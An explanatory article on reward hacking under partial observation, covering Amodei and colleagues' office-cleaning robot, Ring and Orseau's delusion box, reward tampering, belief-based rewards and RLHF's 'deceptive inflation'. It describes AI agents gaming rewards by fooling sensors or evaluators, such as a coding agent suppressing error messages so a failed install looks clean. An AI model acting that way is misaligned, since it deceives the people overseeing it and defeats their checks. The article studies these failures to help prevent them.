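# Partially observed goals: how rewards computed from imperfect perception invite an agent to fool the sensors

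## What the 2016 paper argued, and the earlier work it drew on

A partially observed goal is a goal about the state of the world that can be checked only through imperfect perception. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal (the reward). If a designer wants a clean room but can judge it only through a camera, the designer will compute the reward from the camera's picture. The agent can then earn reward by cleaning the room or by altering the picture, and altering the picture is often easier.

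Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed partially observed goals as one of six causes of reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way that defeats the designer's intent. Scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley collaborated on the paper. Olah (2016) announced it that June in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He thought worries about AI had mostly been hypothetical and speculative, and he presented the paper as an attempt to ground them in real machine learning research. The paper therefore focuses on accidents and barely discusses superintelligence. Its running example is a fictional robot that cleans an office.

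### The robot that closes its eyes

The state of the office is how things are at a given moment, including where the messes and the robot are. At each step the robot takes an action, the state changes and the robot receives a reward. In the simplest model, a Markov decision process, the robot always knows the state. Real robots do not always know it, and the standard model for them is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces POMDPs with a robot finding its way around an office building in which a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. A POMDP keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function of the simpler model. It adds a set of observations, which the robot receives through its sensors, and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which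 gives the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′.

The reward function in this definition, R(s, a), takes the true state as its input rather than the observation, so the robot receives the correct reward even when it is lost.

Amodei and colleagues start by observing that most reinforcement learning systems assume the agent experiences reward directly, however poorly it perceives everything else. The assumption is harmless in a video game, where the score is part of the program. But a robot that cleans an office has a task in the external world, and it can check the result only through a camera that gives an imperfect view of part of the office. The designer has no perfect measure of success to compute the reward from, and so uses a partial one, such as the number of messes the robot sees, which the robot can reduce to zero by closing its eyes.

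Suppose the office has five messes, the robot can clear one a minute, and at the end of each minute it loses a point for every mess in view. Over ten minutes, a robot that cleans loses 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, then nothing, for a total of −10. A robot that shuts its eyes at once scores 0. If the designer could score both by the actual floor, the cleaner would still get −10 and the other robot would get −50. The true return is the total value of what actually happened. The observed return is the total as it appears to whatever assigns the reward, and it is all the learning algorithm has to work with.

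The authors write that the robot "may think the office is clean" once its eyes are closed. The calculation does not need this. A robot that knew perfectly well that the floor was filthy would collect the same 0 points, because the reward depends on the picture and not on what the robot believes. (They grant that some reward defined on actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, though it is often too unwieldy to use.)

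Elsewhere in the paper, the robot disables its vision, covers messes with material it cannot see through, or hides when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new types of mess. Disabling its vision affects only the robot's own view, so anyone who walks in will still see the dirt. An opaque cover hides the mess itself and can block a visitor's view as well as the robot's. When the robot hides, people can still see the messes, but they cannot tell the robot about them, so what they know does not affect the reward. The paper's discussion of human oversight adds the example of a mess hidden under the rug, out of sight of the user whose reaction supplies the score.

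### How this cause differs from the other five

Amodei and colleagues give five further causes of reward hacking:

- Complicated systems have more bugs, and some of those bugs will affect the reward. Players have found ways to run arbitrary code from inside Super Mario.
- Abstract rewards refer to concepts that a neural network has to learn, and specially constructed inputs can fool such networks.
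- Goodhart's law describes measures that track success only until someone optimises them. A robot paid by its consumption of bleach may pour bleach down the drain.
- Feedback loops let part of an objective amplify itself, as when an advertising system shows popular advertisements in larger type and so makes them more popular.
- Environmental embedding is the fact that some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough reach could alter that device.

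The items on the list overlap. The number of messes in view tracks success until a robot optimises it, so Goodhart's law also applies to the robot that closes its eyes. Partial observation adds an explanation of why the designer had to settle for such a measure.

The most important distinction is between partial observation and environmental embedding. When the robot closes its eyes, the reward mechanism still works as designed, counting the visible messes, finding none and rewarding the robot accordingly. Under environmental embedding, the agent changes the mechanism itself. The paper's own example, a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor counting its score, blurs the distinction slightly because it also involves a sensor. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Amodei and colleagues cite, gives a clearer example. A chess judge looks at the board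 and issues 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the agent has modified its reward sensor so that it always reads 1. This corruption happens after the judge has correctly assessed the board, whereas closing the robot's eyes corrupts the information before the assessment.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, later drew the same distinction between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input. In one of their hypothetical examples of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. The older word "wireheading" does not reliably distinguish the two. Amodei and colleagues use it for environmental embedding, while *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reserves it for the subset of reward hacking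 that tampers with the observation channel.

Sensor-fooling, in the narrow sense used here, means raising the observed return by changing what the sensors or the evaluator receive, without achieving the goal. The evaluator is the person, program or model whose judgement supplies the reward. In exploited misreading, by contrast, the agent seeks outcomes that the evaluator already misjudges, without changing what the sensors or the evaluator receive. If the camera cannot tell a coffee stain from brown carpet, a robot can skip the brown carpet without losing reward. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent may simply visit states to which the reward function wrongly assigns a high value. Better image recognition would fix the coffee stain problem but would not stop a robot from closing its eyes.

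It is sometimes unclear whether a behaviour counts as tampering. A robot that parks facing a blank wall has changed what its camera receives, but a robot has to be free to turn around. Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it takes the relationship between world and observation outside its intended range. That is sensible, but the designer still has to specify the intended range.

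Amodei and colleagues reject the view that these problems are just bad reward design, to be fixed case by case. They argue that general causes such as partial observation make the right objective hard for any designer to choose. They seem to be right about partial observation, since even a more careful designer, who can pick a better measure of a clean office, still has to rely on some sensor to take it.

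### The delusion box

Most earlier work on the problem was theoretical. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. The environment sends out an observation oₑ, the box applies a function d, and the agent receives o = d(oₑ). The agent chooses d as part of each action. At the start, d leaves observations unchanged, so an agent that never uses the box receives exactly what the environment sends.

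Ring and Orseau compare four agents to see which would use it. All are idealised planners with unlimited computation, and they differ in what they value and how they weigh the future.

The reinforcement-learning agent values the reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. It can program the box to replace that number with 1. Whether this is worthwhile depends on P(box), the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and on r̄, the reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P(box), even if the attempt earns nothing in a world that has no box. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P(box) · r̄ + (1 − P(box)), which generously assumes perfect reward in a world without one. So the agent will use the box once

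P(box) > P(box) · r̄ + 1 − P(box).

Collecting the terms in P(box) gives P(box) · (2 − r̄) > 1, or

P(box) > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work switches, at the latest, when it is two-thirds sure of the box, and one that expects 0.9 switches when it is about 91% sure. Either may switch sooner, because every assumption in the derivation favours honest work. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to make P(box) as high as necessary. Raising the reward for honest work therefore delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, unless honest work already gives the maximum reward.

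Hibbard (2011) remarks in *Model-based Utility Functions* that these arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves present them as "statements" and "arguments", not theorems. The agent can also use the box without penalty, and the box responds perfectly. A real robot has to discover how to fool its sensors, and doing so may have drawbacks. The inequality shows what such an agent has reason to do, but it is not evidence that a trained system will do it.

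The goal-seeking agent values reaching a goal only once, and the value halves with every step of delay. It judges success from its observations alone, so it can program the box to produce the shortest string of observations that counts as success. If that string has length m and reaching the goal without the box takes l steps, the agent uses the box when P(box) exceeds 2 to the power m − l. For three observations against ten steps of work, the threshold is 1/128. Long tasks with a short proof of completion, such as cleaning an office, are about the worst case.

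The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly, so it sets the box to emit something monotonous. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which values observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, has little use for the box, because it learns little from a sequence it programmed itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that this holds only if the box cannot produce pure random noise and the agent cannot already predict the environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, but Hibbard objects that its aims are too specialised to help with the variety of agents people will want to build.

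Of the four agents, the goal-seeker is most like the cleaning robot that closes its eyes. The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as a separate part of its observation, so it can overwrite the reward and still see the world. The goal-seeker has to replace the observations themselves, so it can no longer see the world. The same is true of the cleaning robot, because its reward is computed from the picture and it cannot raise that reward by tampering without corrupting the picture.

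This offers some protection because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, an agent that shares its observations with the reward function needs them to act, and so has a reason to keep them informative. If the reward function uses a separate ceiling camera instead, that reason disappears, because the robot can blind the camera and still find its way around. But the protection is weak when a blind robot that does nothing gets the maximum reward, as in the office example.

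Ring and Orseau next let the environment rewrite the agent's code. Under reasonable conditions, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box then behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive, because only losing its code can interrupt its constant reward of 1. Amodei and colleagues warn, more mildly, that an agent that has found an easy hack "won't be inclined to stop".

### Which remedies bear on closed eyes

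Amodei and colleagues offer ten preliminary remedies for reward hacking, but several do not address partially observed goals. Careful engineering can remove software bugs, and training a fixed reward function in advance can stop the agent from influencing that function. Neither remedy stops a robot from gaining reward by shutting its eyes, because doing so requires no bug and does not change the reward function.

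The 2016 paper states that capping the reward also fails. A cap removes the attraction of rare, enormous payoffs, but an agent that closes its eyes needs only the ordinary maximum, which it can get easily every time. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, has since tested the related hope that gaming a bounded reward would not be worthwhile. His agents had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides the task reward, they received a satisfaction signal for relieving built-in needs, capped at a total of 0.75 per attempt. One extra action reset the needs directly. With that action available, 2 of 80 training runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

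The closed-eyed robot's hack is the best policy under the reward it has, but Metoyer's agents failed for a somewhat different reason. On every layout Metoyer checked, solving the task earned more reward than the cap, so the agents were not following their incentives. They failed to learn, and their behaviour stayed close to random. Still, the result counts against relying on caps even where the incentives look sound. A penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset action restored performance on the task in every run.

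Combining several rewards, by averaging them or taking the lowest, makes a hack harder because the agent must defeat more than one measure. The 2016 paper warns that some bad behaviours affect all the measures together. For example, a second camera adds little protection if the robot can switch off the lights.

The most promising idea on the list for this cause is an adversarial reward function, a scorer that is itself an agent and can explore the environment for situations that the robot treats as high in reward but a human would label as low. A scorer that can walk over and lift the cover is harder to fool than a fixed formula applied to a camera image, though it would still see only part of the environment. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" adds that the checking agent would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense", but does not explain how to ensure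 this.

Trip wires aim only to detect the problem, not to solve it. The designer leaves a plausible weakness within the agent's reach, such as a shutter on the camera, and stops the agent if it exploits that weakness. But a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and cheat in a less obvious way.

Amodei and colleagues thought the subject needed experiments more than further theory, and they asked for more realistic versions of the delusion box. A box is easy to attach to an existing test environment, but they saw more value in environments whose ordinary dynamics let an agent delude itself. In a rich enough physics simulation, for example, an agent could alter the light waves around it and so distort its own perception. They wanted to find learning methods that achieve the external objective across a wide range of such environments, including ones where the opportunity for delusion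 takes a form the designer did not plan.

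## Rewarding what the agent believes instead of what it sees

A robot with its eyes closed sees no mess, but it has no reason to believe that the office is clean. A designer could compute the reward from the robot's beliefs about the office instead of from the latest picture. Kaelbling and colleagues set out the mathematics for this in 1998, and Amodei and colleagues rely on it in their 2016 paper when they grant that some reward computed from actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective.

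The agent keeps a belief state b, a probability distribution over the possible states given everything it has done and observed. After it takes action a and receives observation o, it updates the probability of each state s′:

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum gives the probability of reaching state s′ under the old belief, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. The factor O(s′, a, o) then weights each state by how likely it was to produce the observation o. The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

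Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts out knowing only that it is not at the goal, so it assigns a probability of one third to each of the other cells. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten, and does not see the goal. Its belief across the four cells, from west to east, becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another attempt with the same result, it becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot has learned that it is probably at the eastern end, although both times it saw only that it was not at the goal.

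The reward for holding belief b and taking action a is the average of the true reward over the states the agent might be in:

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · R(s, a)

Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks strange, because the agent seems to earn reward just for thinking that all is well. They answer that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of the world and of its own sensors, so the belief state gives the true probabilities and ρ is the true expected reward. A policy optimal for ρ is therefore also optimal for the original problem. Because the starting belief and the record of actions and observations determine b, ρ is also a reward on actions and observations.

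The 2016 paper calls such a reward "prohibitively hard to use in practice", mainly because of its long-term dependencies. The value of a blank picture depends on every earlier picture and action. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations, there are 10²⁰ histories after ten steps. A belief state summarises the history, but in the 1998 methods it needs a separate entry for every possible state of the office, which Kaelbling and colleagues list as a weakness. To supply R, the designer also has to say which states of the office count as clean.

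### The cleaning robot, paid for its beliefs

Suppose a mess is present with probability 0.9. The robot can close its eyes or clean. Cleaning lowers its reward by 0.2 and removes a mess with probability 0.95. After cleaning, the robot looks at the floor with a reliable camera.

Cleaning leaves the room clean with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.955, so it is worth 0.755 after subtracting the 0.2 penalty for cleaning. Closing the eyes produces a blank view whether or not there is a mess, so O is the same for both states and the belief that the room is clean stays at 0.1.

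| Reward | Close eyes | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if no mess is in view | 1 | 0.755 |
| Probability that the room is clean | 0.1 | 0.755 |

The robot's eyes are just as easy to close as before, but an agent that models them correctly gains nothing by it.

The repair depends on that model. Suppose the model treats any view without a mess as proof that there is no mess. The belief then jumps to 1 when the robot closes its eyes, and a robot that learns by trial and error will discover that closing them gives a reward of 1 again. A robot that only planned inside the faulty model would not try it, because it would expect to see the mess nine times in ten even with its eyes closed. The error has to be severe, though. If the model gives a blank view probability e when there is a mess, and probability 1 when there is none, the belief after closing the eyes is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9e). That exceeds 0.755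 only if e is below about 0.036.

A robot with a perfect model, and therefore accurate beliefs, can still get more reward by avoiding evidence if the designer turns belief into reward in the wrong way. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 when its belief that the room is clean exceeds 0.9, and nothing otherwise. If its belief is 0.92, it gets 1 by not looking. If it looks, it finds the room clean with probability 0.92 and otherwise gets nothing, so its expected reward is only 0.92.

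A reward linear in belief, like ρ, removes this incentive. Looking moves the belief to 1 or to 0, but the average is still 0.92, because an agent with a correct model can't expect evidence to shift its belief in a particular direction. If the robot can still act on what it finds, looking is better, because cleaning only when there is a mess brings the expected total to 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.98.

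Other rewards encourage the agent to look but don't depend on whether it does the task. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) describes a language model that looks up documents and earns reward for the resulting drop in its uncertainty about the answer. A cleaning robot rewarded this way would earn as much for becoming certain that a room is dirty as for becoming certain that it is clean, so this kind of reward can only supplement a reward for the task.

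### Why a single picture is not enough

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019) that grading each camera image very carefully is no substitute for considering histories or beliefs, because different states of the world can produce the same image. He sets reward tampering aside and imagines an ideal grader, a wise person who considers each image at length before giving it a number. Even this grader could not tell from the image alone what a black image means, or whether a picture of people dying is real or a perfect fake.

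The effect of any grade therefore depends on what else the agent can do. In an example from a comment under the essay, a designer wants an agent to collect the blue blocks in a room and rewards it for seeing blue. This may work if the agent can only move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint. For Turner, alignment is a property of a reward function together with an environment, so a designer cannot check it by inspecting the reward function alone.

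He claims that, for a far-sighted agent that can find the best policy, there may be no reward on single images whose best policy is one the designer wants. This is a stronger claim than that designers often choose bad rewards, and he argues for it informally without proving it. The problem extends to rewards on the last n observations unless n is very large, though rich observations probably ease it. It does not arise when the agent observes the whole state, or when people grade whole sequences of observations. The argument is compatible with the 1998 construction, since ρ uses the entire history, and it suggests that the long-term dependencies in the equivalent reward are often unavoidable.

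### Hibbard's model-based utility

Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the designer supplies the model, with its states already labelled. In the 2012 journal version of *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposed a method for agents that have to learn their model. The agent infers a model of its environment from its interactions, then computes utility as a function of that model. Such an agent can predict that a delusion box will change its observations without changing the world, so it has no incentive to use the box.

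The designer cannot know in advance which part of a learned model will represent a mess, so the utility function has to start as a description that the agent matches to structures in the model. Hibbard accepts that such descriptions are prior assumptions about the environment and that the approach will not work in every environment, but he expects it to work for agents that humans design to act in the physical world. He gives two examples in support, and Everitt and colleagues later noted that he had shown only for specific cases how the method solves the problem.

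Matching the description to the model may be the hardest part. In the discussion under Turner's essay, one participant proposed much the same scheme, and another asked whether it could produce an agent that really maximises diamonds. The learned representation would have to separate diamonds cleanly from everything else, or the agent would fill the world with whatever else the representation classifies as diamonds. The first participant saw progress on image classifiers that resist deliberately misleading inputs as a reason for optimism.

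In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) replied to the worry about inaccurate models by arguing that an agent with a bad model will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. This is true of generally bad models, but a model can be right about pistols and wrong about blank views. That mistake raises the agent's reward, so pursuing reward gives the agent no reason to correct it. The correction has to come from elsewhere, for example from training the model to predict what the robot will see when it opens its eyes.

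### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna worked out the conditions more exactly in their 2019 paper on reward tampering (revised in 2021). They use the term RF-input tampering for interference with the information that reaches the reward function (RF).

In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid, and the designer wants diamonds in a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can tamper with its view by visiting two special tiles. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures taped to the camera lens, which follow the agent wherever it goes. Trying to add a fifth picture removes them all. The agent gets the most reward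 by covering all four tiles of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

They analyse the incentive with a causal influence diagram, a graph of which variables affect which. One path runs from the agent's action, through the relationship between world and observation, to the observation and then the reward. Tampering could not be a useful way to get reward without this path, but the path doesn't guarantee that it is. Another path runs from the observation to the agent's next action and on to later reward. It represents the protection that comes from the agent sharing sensors with the reward function. In the grid this protection is weak, because an agent that already knows the way to the goal area hardly needs to see.

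Everitt and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to make the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, a history-based reward that avoids the problem must exist, because the designer can reward the agent for following that policy. In the grid, the agent would be rewarded only if it stepped up, stepped right and stopped. But as they say, a designer who knew the right policy could usually program it directly. A useful history-based reward would have to detect that the task was complete, however the agent had done it.

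The other solution, from Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's belief state and use observations only to keep the beliefs accurate. This works under three conditions.

Rewarding an agent for its beliefs requires a way to read them. In a trained network, the belief state may be a long list of unlabeled numbers. If the reward function decodes some belief states incorrectly, the agent can earn reward by getting into those states, just as it could earn reward from misleading pictures.

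The observations have to be informative, because a belief state contains no information beyond what is in the history. Training a model to predict observations also encourages it to track the real diamonds only if some later observation could reveal them. This holds in the grid, because the view starts clean and the agent can always clear the lens. If the pictures were permanent, training would give the agent little reason to track the diamonds once the lens was fully covered. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the designer can encourage revealing observations by giving reward only when it is clear that the task is complete. Like the threshold at 0.9, this rule encourages the agent to look when its belief is below the threshold and discourages it from looking when its belief is above. Setting the threshold closer to certainty reduces how much the agent can gain by looking away.

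The predictive model also has to be stable. If retraining changes how the model encodes 90% confidence in a state from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), a fixed reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates such changes when it plans may have a reason to stop anyone from updating its model. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that plans as if its current model will stay in use. They show that this agent has no incentive to influence the model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

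### When the reward signal is the only evidence

These solutions assume that somebody can specify what each state is worth. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked what happens when the agent has to learn this from the reward signal. In their model, each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function Cₛ turns it into the reward the agent observes. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than it would under the best policy for its actual environment.

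Their "no free lunch" theorem holds that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with another in which every state's true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, so it loses in one any reward it gains in the other.

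In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives the maximum reading. Suppose the sensor shows a reward of 1 an hour for showering and 0.6 for baking cakes. In one world, showering is really worth 0 and baking 0.6. In the mirror world, showering is really worth 1 and baking 0.4. Over ten hours, a robot that only bakes earns 6 in the first world and 4 in the mirror world, while a robot that only showers earns 0 and 10. Every plan's two totals add up to 10. The robot can minimize its worst-case shortfall by dividing its time equally, which leaves it 3 points short of the best plan in either world. The reward signal doesn't show that the shower reading is wrong, even though this may seem obvious to a person.

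An agent that has beliefs about the true reward can still fail. Everitt and colleagues also consider a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one. The agent can reach any state and stay there, high rewards are plentiful, and only two states are corrupt. In some cases it still loses almost everything, 0.99 per step out of a possible 1 if a hundred states are at risk. This does not contradict the 1998 result, which depends on the designer supplying both the reward function and a correct model of the sensors.

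It helps if the agent can learn about a state while it is in a different one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so it has nothing to check the shower's reading against. With other sources of information, a robot in the kitchen can learn about the shower by watching an expert, reading stories about how people live or receiving an occasional careful human evaluation. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can find a state's true reward by taking a majority vote of assessments from more than 2q other states, so three are enough when only one state is corrupt. A single assessment is enough if it comes from a state known to be safe.

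The guarantee assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is and not on which state it is assessing. This is reasonable for a short-circuited sensor, but less so for a human evaluator with a consistent bias, who would make the same mistakes wherever the agent is. The 2017 paper suggests analysing such cases under different assumptions.

### Belief-based rewards in trained models

Everitt and colleagues left the question of whether training can make an agent's beliefs transparent to experiments. In 2026 several groups trained language models on rewards computed from beliefs, mainly to improve how the models gather information or report facts, not to keep them from fooling sensors.

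In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained models to play Twenty Questions. After each reply, they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer and rewarded any increase. Their larger model, with 4 billion parameters, found the answer in 34% of test games, compared with 24% for a model trained mainly on whether it won. For the smaller model, the figures were 25% and 17%. Too much weight on the belief reward made training collapse.

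The method rewards belief in the correct answer, so the designer must already know that answer, and a cleaning robot's designer has no such record of the floor. Auzina and colleagues also ignore decreases in belief, so a model that loses confidence in the right answer and then regains it is rewarded for the recovery. If decreases counted, it would gain nothing overall. They found this version the most stable in training, and a penalty for extra turns limits what a model could gain by wavering. Still, it is a small example of how a sensible-looking change can let a model earn reward without ending up with a more accurate belief.

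*Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains one model to state its beliefs, with degrees of uncertainty, and another to act on them. The first model's reward depends partly on whether its statements match the actual state of the environment. Rewarding accurate beliefs, whether favorable or unfavorable, addresses the readability condition more directly, but the designer again needs access to the true state during training. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) includes a task closer to a history-based reward. The agent has to find an orange and a lemon hidden in four boxes, and its answer may name only boxes it has opened.

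The stability condition appears in *Features as Rewards* by Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a language model's internal activity whether a factual claim has support. They then used the probes' outputs to reward the model for retracting or correcting false claims. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained could not raise its reward by changing how it encoded its beliefs. It could still learn to write corrections that the frozen copy misjudged.

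The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations (false claims stated as fact). Of those 58 percentage points, only 10 came from the model itself becoming less prone to hallucinate, while 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it and 13 from the corrections themselves. The probes had also learned from labels produced by a separate model with web search, which is feedback from elsewhere in the 2017 paper's sense.

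The experiment closest to the cleaning robot is a small one in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), which trained simple networks in a simulated world where people ask for water that may be clean or poisoned. It measures harm by what happens to the person, not by a report of it, and the network assumes the worst about any action whose result it does not know. The same rule would make a cleaning robot treat a blank view as a dirty floor. The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. Balogh's guarantees require a correct model of what follows each action, a fixed encoding of the situation and protected updates. These requirements closely match the conditions for belief-based rewards. The guarantees also depend on a witness, either a supervising network or a sensor, to make the person's state observable, and Balogh ran separate trials with falsified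 witnesses to find where the method stops working.

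## When the evaluator sees only part of what the agent did

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers there and at DeepMind trained agents without writing a reward function. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that was closer to the goal. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how good a behaviour is, and this model supplied the reward. About 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. But a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

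The robot didn't need to know anything about the camera. In some clips the hand would have lined up with the object by chance, the evaluator would have preferred those clips, and training would have made them more common. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This is closer to exploiting a misreading than to fooling a sensor, because the camera worked as intended and the flat picture was already ambiguous. The fix depended on somebody noticing the trick and working out what the picture lacked. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists algorithms that bypassed human oversight of physical manipulation tasks among its 26 anecdotes, most of which come from research that was not looking for such behaviour.

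Many language models, like a cleaning robot scored by a separate ceiling camera, don't need the evaluator's view to do their work. A person who rates a chatbot's answer usually has not seen the web pages the chatbot read, and a person who reads a coding agent's summary has not seen every command the agent ran.

### What training on partial feedback maximizes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences of partial observation for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that companies use to train chatbots and that the 2017 experiment also used. In the paper's model, the agent sees the whole state, while the evaluator sees only partial observations of it.

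Let s be the full sequence of states in one attempt at a task and G(s) its true return. The usual analysis of RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees s and prefers it to another sequence s′ with probability

σ(β · (G(s) − G(s′)))

The function σ turns the difference in return into a probability, and β sets how consistently the evaluator picks the better attempt. Given enough comparisons, a learning algorithm can recover G up to a constant, which is all it needs to find the best policy.

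Lang and colleagues replace the true returns with the evaluator's estimates. The evaluator sees a sequence of observations O(s), forms a belief B about which states could have produced it, and compares the average returns under that belief. An algorithm that ignores this step will learn the wrong function:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all sequences s′

J is a policy's expected true return, and J_obs is its expected observed return, the average of G_obs. Training maximizes J_obs instead of J.

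Rewarding an agent according to its own beliefs works when the agent has a correct model of the world and of its sensors. Here the reward depends on the evaluator's beliefs, and the evaluator doesn't know the agent's policy. Lang and colleagues show that this ignorance is essential to the problem, because an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy and how the environment works would make J_obs equal to J, even without observing anything. A real evaluator has to guess how the agent tends to behave, and training keeps changing that behavior.

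### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can overestimate an attempt, when G_obs(s) exceeds G(s), or underestimate it. Averaging each kind of error over everything a policy does gives its overestimation error and its underestimation error. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs.
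- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower J.

Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on next steps. If the explanation takes the whole hour, the adviser is better informed but the research suffers.

Lang and colleagues prove that when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that maximizes J_obs but not J must show at least one of these failures, compared with any truly optimal policy that does not also maximize J_obs. The proof is short. Let Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π) be the amount by which a policy π looks better than it is. Let π* be the truly best policy and π_obs the one that looks best. By definition,

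J_obs(π_obs) ≥ J_obs(π*)

Replacing each J_obs with J + Δ and rearranging gives

Δ(π_obs) − Δ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π_obs)

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that a worse policy can win only if the evaluator's error shifts in its favour by at least as much as the policy loses in true return. Since this error, Δ, is the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, such a shift means that overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen. A rise in overestimation comes with a higher J_obs and is called deceptive inflation, while a fall in underestimation comes with a lower true return J and is called overjustification.

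None of this requires the agent to intend to deceive. A wrong estimate also doesn't prove that training has failed. Lang and colleagues construct truly optimal policies that the evaluator overestimates and worse policies that the evaluator underestimates.

### The hidden installation error

The main example is an agent that installs software by typing commands, while the evaluator reads a log of the output. The agent can add a few characters to a command to discard any error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows nothing, just as it would if the agent had never tried.

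Suppose that a successful installation is worth 3, a failed one −5 and doing nothing 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. Success leaves a message in the log. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has hidden a failure, and so values an empty log at 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5.

| Policy | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −0.5 |
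| Attempt, leave errors visible | −1 | −1 |
| Attempt, hide errors | −1 | 1.25 |

Hiding errors appears to return 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 1.25, so training will favour it even though doing nothing has a higher true return. Hiding errors looks 2.25 better than it is, while doing nothing looks 0.5 worse than it is. This 2.75 difference in the evaluator's error more than offsets the loss of 1 in true return. This is deceptive inflation, and it also meets the definition of overjustification because the evaluator underestimates doing nothing but never underestimates hiding errors.

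A more suspicious evaluator would not solve the problem in this example. If the evaluator thinks a silent log hides a failure with probability p, it estimates the reward as −5p for doing nothing and 1.5 − 2.5p for hiding errors. Raising p therefore lowers the estimate for doing nothing twice as fast as the estimate for hiding errors. Hiding errors looks better than doing nothing at every p, and better than leaving errors visible at every p below 1.

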